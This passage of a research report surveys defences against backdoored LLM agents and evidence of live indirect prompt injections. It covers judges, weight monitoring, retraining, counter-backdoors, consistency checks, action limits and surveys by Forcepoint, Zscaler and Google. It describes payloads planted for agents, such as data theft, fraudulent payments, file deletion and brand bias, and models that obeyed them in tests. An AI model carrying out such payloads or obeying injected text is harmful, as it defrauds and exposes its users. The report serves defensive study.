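GPT-5 mini was perfect on the web but worse than guessing in customer service. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since a call that sends data to a server can be legitimate, and a judge needs to know the user's goal and the agent's earlier steps to tell. But the two judges' instructions also differed. Only the web version told the judge to look for attempts to smuggle out data, although leaking data was the payload in both settings. The experiment can't isolate the effect of this omission.

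The web result is still the study's best evidence of a working run-time defence. It suggests that judging the action is more promising than searching the page for a trigger, because the action reveals the attack even if the text before it looks harmless. The researchers recommend guardrails that compare every action with the whole history of the run, but did not build any.

### Weight inspection

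For models that already contained a backdoor when the developer obtained them, Boisvert and colleagues tried *Watch the Weights*, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan. It monitors a model's internal activity as it runs and raises an alarm when the activity leaves the range recorded on ordinary data. Boisvert's team recorded that range on 1,000 customer service examples and 10,000 web examples from the same sources as the clean retraining data.

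The method flagged every attack, but also 97% of the clean customer-service tasks and 100% of the clean web tasks. Because it flagged every web input, its perfect detection rate on the web is not evidence that it can recognise an attack.

The researchers blame a mismatch between the calibration data and the tests. In customer service, most of the calibration examples showed general tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked unusual. A developer could reduce that problem by calibrating on the agent's real work. The explanation fits the web result less well, because those calibration examples came from web browsing. Web agents also keep opening pages that no earlier recording contains, so it is hard to define a range of normal activity in advance.

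### Retraining on clean data

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from their shopping agents by fine-tuning them again on about 105 clean trajectories, 30% of the original shopping data. The average attack success rate fell from 94.5% to 94.4% when the defender knew which layers of the model the attacker had changed, and from 95.4% to 94.4% when the defender did not. Rates for individual models changed by up to six percentage points in either direction, or two tasks in a test set of about 36.

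The trigger's position did not visibly affect the outcome. In the operating-system task, where the trigger was in the user's instruction, the average attack success rate rose from 98.3% to 100% in one setting and fell to 96.7% in the other.

Retraining on more data than a hundred trajectories has not worked much better. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored database agent on 3,000 general conversations, and its ASR was still 93%. The backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted survived training on thousands of clean examples, and those in Kerkoporta survived reinforcement learning, because neither kind of training included the trigger.

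### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and payload, then train the agent on examples in which the known trigger appears and the agent behaves normally. The defender hopes this training will remove both backdoors. Huang and colleagues from ServiceNow Research and Mila tested this method in 2026 on tool-calling agents built on Qwen3-8B.

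The experiments covered 115 pairs of backdoors that differed in both trigger and payload. In 15 pairs, the second backdoor failed to take hold. In the other 100, planting it erased the original backdoor in 56 cases, while the original persisted in 15 and partially survived in 10. In the remaining 19, the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old payload. In eight of those 19, the old trigger set off the new payload in at least half of the tests, so a defender who uses this method should choose a harmless payload for the second backdoor.

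Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of what was left. The ASR of the attacker's payload fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This figure somewhat overstates the removal step's effectiveness, because the selection favoured models in which the original backdoor had not persisted after the first step.

In the toy model, this method should not work. With separate weights for the attacker's trigger $A$ and the defender's trigger $B$,

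$$p = \sigma(b + w_Ax_A + w_Bx_B),$$

examples that contain only $B$ leave $w_A$ unchanged. The success of the method suggests that backdoors in real models share some of their machinery. Suppose that either trigger makes the model enter the same state of recognition, with $r = 1$, and that a single weight $u$ connects this state to malicious actions:

$$p = \sigma(b + ur).$$

Training the model to behave normally after $B$ lowers $u$, which disables $A$ as well.

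Two findings support this account. The researchers had trained their models to announce that they had recognised a trigger before carrying out the payload, using the same wording for all triggers of one type. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original payload never persisted. When the removal examples taught the agent to acknowledge the trigger but decline the payload, the agent still recognised the trigger in every test but stopped carrying out the payload.

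The method may therefore depend on the two backdoors being alike. The same researchers built both by the same procedure, but a real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's. The model that writes the poisoned examples also seems to matter. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had survived the first step, using examples from a different model, and four no longer survived. But they had picked the five strongest survivors, and some might also have failed in a repeat with the original examples.

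Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four backdoors, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78. In a further test, removing the defender's backdoor afterwards cleared 19 of 21 cases.

All the triggers were in the system prompt or the user's message, so the experiments do not show whether the method works for observation triggers. The results for matching types suggest that a defender of a web agent should put the known trigger in a page or tool output, where the attacker's trigger is likely to be. Neither this placement nor the method's effect on models other than Qwen3-8B has been tested.

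### Comparing the agent's plan with the request

Li and colleagues proposed a defence, ReAgent, that looks for contradictions in the agent's behaviour. At each step, the agent's own model checks whether the action matches the preceding thought. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs the user's request from all the thoughts and compares it with the actual one. The first check can catch an attack that changes only the actions. If the attack also changes the thoughts, the second check may catch it, because the reconstructed request will include something the user didn't ask for.

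| Task | Attacks that escaped detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

*Ranges over three models and two kinds of backdoor.*

All the triggers in these tests were words in the user's instruction, so the study did not test triggers in the environment. In principle the check should also work on those, because it compares the agent's thoughts, its actions and the user's request, and does not look for the trigger. For example, sending a customer's address to an unknown server contradicts the request wherever the trigger was.

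False alarms could be more common with real observations. An agent often has good reason to change its plan after reading a page, and the reconstructed request may then contain details the user never mentioned. Li and colleagues saw such harmless differences cause false alarms, for example when the user gave an exact price limit and the reconstruction included only a price range.

At the rates measured for shopping, most alarms would be false. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a backdoor that changed both thoughts and actions, the check missed 12% of attacks and raised an alarm on 17% of clean runs. In the earlier invented example of a million runs with 624 hijacked purchases, it would catch about 549 of them and raise about 170,000 false alarms.

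The second check also runs only after the agent has finished, so it can't prevent an attack. The 12% is the share of attacks that would go unnoticed, and even when the check catches an attack, the agent may already have bought the shoes or deleted the files. A developer could run the check before each consequential action, but the request would then have to be reconstructed from fewer of the agent's thoughts.

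Brand preferences are particularly hard to detect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the check has trouble when the payload fits the request, such as when a user asks for sneakers and the agent buys Adidas without considering other brands. In one of their examples, the check caught the purchase because the agent's thoughts included a brand name the user had not mentioned. That clue is weaker when the trigger is in an observation, because a clean agent choosing a shoe from a results page also names a brand.

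### Removing hidden page content

The remaining measures act on what reaches the agent and what the agent can do. In terms of the earlier formula $H = N\,r\,s\,a$, cleaning a page reduces $s$, the share of visits in which the trigger survives conversion to text. If limits and approvals stop a share $q$ of the payloads, the number of hijacked runs becomes

$$H = N\,r\,s\,a\,(1-q).$$

None of the five studies in this section measured how much cleaning changes $s$ or how large $q$ would be, so the following reasoning is based on how the attacks work.

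Boisvert and colleagues put their web trigger in a page element that was invisible to people but appeared in the agent's text version of the page. A harness that passed on only what is visible on the screen should remove it. Their customer-service trigger was an extra field in a customer record, which a harness could remove by passing on only the fields the agent needs, such as the name and order numbers.

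Cleaning doesn't remove the brand name that Yang and colleagues used as a trigger, because shoppers are supposed to see it. It also doesn't remove a trigger in the name of a file that a coding agent has to open. Removing unusual words would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tested a method that ranks words by how much they disrupt the flow of a sentence. An artificial trigger from older research ranked at the top, but their own everyday trigger words ranked around 21st on average.

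Developers should delete the whole poisoned training example, not just the trigger. If the attacker's action stays in the example, training on it makes the model more likely to take that action on ordinary pages.

Huang and colleagues list CaMeL and programs that clean tool outputs among the defences they have yet to test. In CaMeL, one model plans the actions from the user's request and a separate model reads untrusted text, so an observation trigger would not reach the planner. But if the planner leaves the choice of product to the model that reads the results page, that model's brand preference could still determine the purchase.

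### Limiting and approving actions

Limiting an agent's actions can work even if the defender never finds the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues started from a web agent that could not send data to arbitrary servers, so they added an action that let it do so. Without that action, this particular leak would have been impossible. A developer who needs such an action can restrict it to a list of approved destinations.

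The harness has to enforce the restriction, because a model can ignore a rule in its prompt but can't open a connection that the network blocks. The researchers' sample instructions for the web agent forbid it to open addresses outside a given list, but the agent they trained to go to the attacker's website did so in 69% of runs, presumably under the same instructions.

| Payload | List of approved destinations | Spending limit | Approval by the user |
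|---|---|---|---|
| Send customer data to an outside server | Blocks it, unless the attacker can use an approved server | No effect | Works if the user sees the destination and the data |
| Buy a planted product for 10,000 dollars | No effect | Blocks it | Probably works |
| Buy the favoured brand within the user's budget | No effect | No effect | Probably fails |

*Expected effects, not measurements.*

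The overpriced product is the one Wang and colleagues planted. A program could compare the price with the user's limit before every purchase. The biased purchase in the last row breaks no rule, and a user who sees only the chosen shoes has little reason to refuse them. The user would need to see the alternatives the agent passed over to notice the bias.

How well approval works also depends on what the harness shows. A person who approves work based on the agent's summary would miss a payload like those in Kerkoporta, which the final reply left out. The harness should display the exact command, destination or purchase before it takes effect. If it requests approval for every routine step, users may stop reading the requests, so developers have to decide which actions are serious enough to require approval.

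## What has been seen on the live web

An observation trigger can harm ordinary users only if someone writes it into a page, an agent reads it, and the agent's model already contains a backdoor that responds to it. In 2026, several security companies described live pages with text meant for agents. There is much less evidence that deployed agents acted on such text, and the known cases are prompt injections, which need no backdoor.

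### Ten payloads from Forcepoint

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint reported in April 2026.

| What the text told an agent to do | Sewani's classification |
|---|---|
| Send the site a secret API key and keep quiet about a "flag" | Theft of information |
| Refuse questions about the page on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn | Denial of service |
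| Open the site's administration page | Unauthorised navigation |
| Send the user to the site and stop reading | Traffic hijacking |
| Credit a named person, suggest his consulting services and repeat the word "cows" | Unauthorised promotion |
| Delete files, apparently a backup folder | Data destruction |
| Pay 5,000 dollars through PayPal | Financial fraud |
| Change its output, perhaps as a test of which systems obey | Output hijacking |
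| Refuse to process the page | Denial of service |
| Donate through a payment link | Financial fraud |

Nine of the ten texts were invisible to people viewing the page. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection, but several of the examples look more like jokes, or like site owners protecting or advertising themselves. In security puzzles, "flag" is the usual word for the hidden answer. The code comment around the ninth text calls it "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise. The two requests for money are more likely to be fraud.

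Forcepoint found the pages by searching for four stock phrases that address a language model or tell it to disregard its instructions. Sewani doesn't say how many pages the company searched or how it chose these ten, so the sample can't show how common such text is. A count of raw matches wouldn't show this either, because articles that warn about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

The ninth page also contained a string that looked like an internal control code of the AI company Anthropic. Sewani treats the code as fake but reports no test of it. If a provider built a model to refuse whenever it read a certain string, anyone could stop the model's agents on a page by adding that string to it. The string would work like an observation trigger, although the provider would have added the rule openly.

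### How common such text is

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives better figures on how common these injections are. The researchers searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They got 27,860 matches and, after review, confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

| Who supplied the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
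|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content such as job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

In the last two rows, people used sites they don't own to post text meant for agents. A marketplace seller or commenter would need the same access to deliver a backdoor trigger.

The confirmed pages make up about eight in every million. An agent that read twenty randomly chosen pages per task would encounter a confirmed page in about 160 of every million tasks. Real agents don't choose pages at random, though, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found lower rates on the most popular sites, with exceptions that included job and shopping sites.

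The researchers confirmed 15,387 injections when they included two further search services. Of these, 8,894 tried to disrupt the model, usually by making it write nonsense, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. About half of the injections were in the headers that a server sends with a page. An agent working from an accessibility tree would not see these headers.

Injections can stay online for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. An attacker who poisons training data through a website has to keep the trigger online until the trained agent is in use, and on many sites it could evidently stay up for a year. But most of these injections came from site operators, and a hostile comment on someone else's site might disappear sooner.

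Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive for stock phrases, then checked the matches with its Gemini model and, after that, with human reviewers. It found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were simple, and many looked like experiments.

Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute numbers. A rise from 25 pages to 33, for example, would be a 32% increase and could easily be chance. Even if the counts were larger, the increase could come from one site repeating the same text on many pages. One common template in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* appeared on 359 pages of a single host.

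All these surveys are likely to miss some injections. They depend on known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. A site could also show an injection only to certain agents and send the archive's crawler a harmless page.

### Whether agents acted on it

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in mid-2026, describes two campaigns aimed at agents. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that agents seeking help with the library would find it. Text hidden from people presented a three-dollar licence as the solution to an error and told the agent how to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The site also asked human visitors for money.

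Zscaler linked the operator to ten GitHub repositories that led to similar sites. The company doesn't explain in its report how it found the first site or how many sites it checked, so the campaign provides little evidence of how common such sites are.

To test the attack, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 language models in a sandbox. Four made the payment: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit because the researchers wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure. The report does not give the number of runs per model, so some of the other 22 might have paid if they had been run again.

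A spending limit might not have helped much. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen payments of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits. A limit that blocks a $10,000 purchase would let these payments through, so the harness would also have to check who receives the money.

The sandbox result doesn't show that any real user's agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects those payments came from earlier attacks.

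The second campaign used a fake website for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat the site as the official one and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also saw the real one. When the real site was absent, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

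Models followed injected instructions less often in a broader test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 100 distinct injections from its collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, which were supplied in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text, which lacks the markup that shows which passages are hidden. In other formats, some injections failed only because the page was too long for the model.

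These were single summaries, not agent runs, and most of the injected texts were requests for nonsense rather than for a harmful action. An agent's tools and safeguards could raise or lower the rate.

In December 2025, *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, described a scam advert for "military" glasses that was aimed at a working AI review system. Invisible text on the page stated that a compliance team had already approved the advert. The researchers knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a working review system.

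### What injections reveal about backdoors

Everything described so far on live sites is prompt injection. The models that obeyed in the tests were ordinary ones with no known training to respond to the text.

A backdoor trigger only has to reach the model to work. In the summarising test, models explicitly recognised an injection in 838 runs, about ten times as many as the runs in which they obeyed one. In each of those 838 runs, the injected text had survived conversion and entered the model's context. A backdoored model that read a trigger in the same position could carry out the payload, even if it would have refused an injected instruction.

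The live pages show that people write text for agents, that they can place it on other people's sites, and that some of them want money. This is good evidence for the delivery route, but it is no evidence that any of these people has access to a backdoored model.

The surveys would also miss most observation triggers, so even a perfect count of injected instructions would not show how many triggers have been planted. Forcepoint, Google and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* all searched for phrases that address or instruct a model. Triggers such as a brand name, an error message or a sentence about privacy would not match, and a human reviewer would have no reason to flag them.

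### Backdoors in deployed models

The reports by Forcepoint, Zscaler and Google do not identify any published agent model or trajectory dataset with an observation trigger. Researchers built the backdoored agents in the experiments described earlier.

Microsoft said when it presented Lazarus, its neuron-editing method, that it had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security. The statement doesn't cover poisoned trajectories, and it reflects only what one company could observe. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the research justifies preparing but that calling such models "sleeper agents" goes beyond the evidence.

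A lack of reports is weak evidence that no such model is in use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions". A case becomes public only if the trigger fires, someone notices the payload, an investigator traces it to the model, and someone publishes the finding. If each of these four steps had an even chance, only about 6% of cases would become public.

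Let $P_0$ be the probability that a backdoored agent model is in use, as estimated before considering the lack of reports, and let $d$ be the chance that a report would exist if one were. If there are no false reports, the probability after hearing nothing is

$$P_1 = \frac{P_0(1-d)}{1-P_0d}.$$

With an invented starting estimate of 10% and $d = 6\%$, the absence of reports lowers the probability only to 9.5%. If reports were very likely, with $d = 90\%$, it would fall to 1.1%.

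The value of $d$ depends on the backdoor. A lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a model that deletes files whenever it reads a common word, but it is little evidence against a backdoor triggered by a rare string that nobody has used yet. Lazarus also describes a backdoor that fires once the date reaches 2027. Users could run such a model every day before then without seeing the payload. A backdoor that makes a model favor a brand could fire constantly and still go unreported.

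Examining published models would give better evidence than waiting for incidents. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft has identified three signals that can indicate a poisoned model. A scan could confirm that a model has a backdoor, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

### Buying a way into training data

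The evidence that outsiders can alter training data is more direct. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) examined image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Developers download the images themselves, often long after the list was compiled. If a website's domain name has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

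The researchers calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images, for about $60. As one remedy, they proposed publishing a digital fingerprint of each file so that developers could detect a replacement.

This demonstration involved images rather than agent trajectories, and the researchers did not plant a backdoor in a deployed model. An expired domain cannot alter a dataset like AgentInstruct, which stores the text of every page the agent saw. But a developer who records new trajectories on live websites would record whatever the new owner of an expired domain puts there. A fingerprint would help little in that case, because ordinary web pages change all the time.
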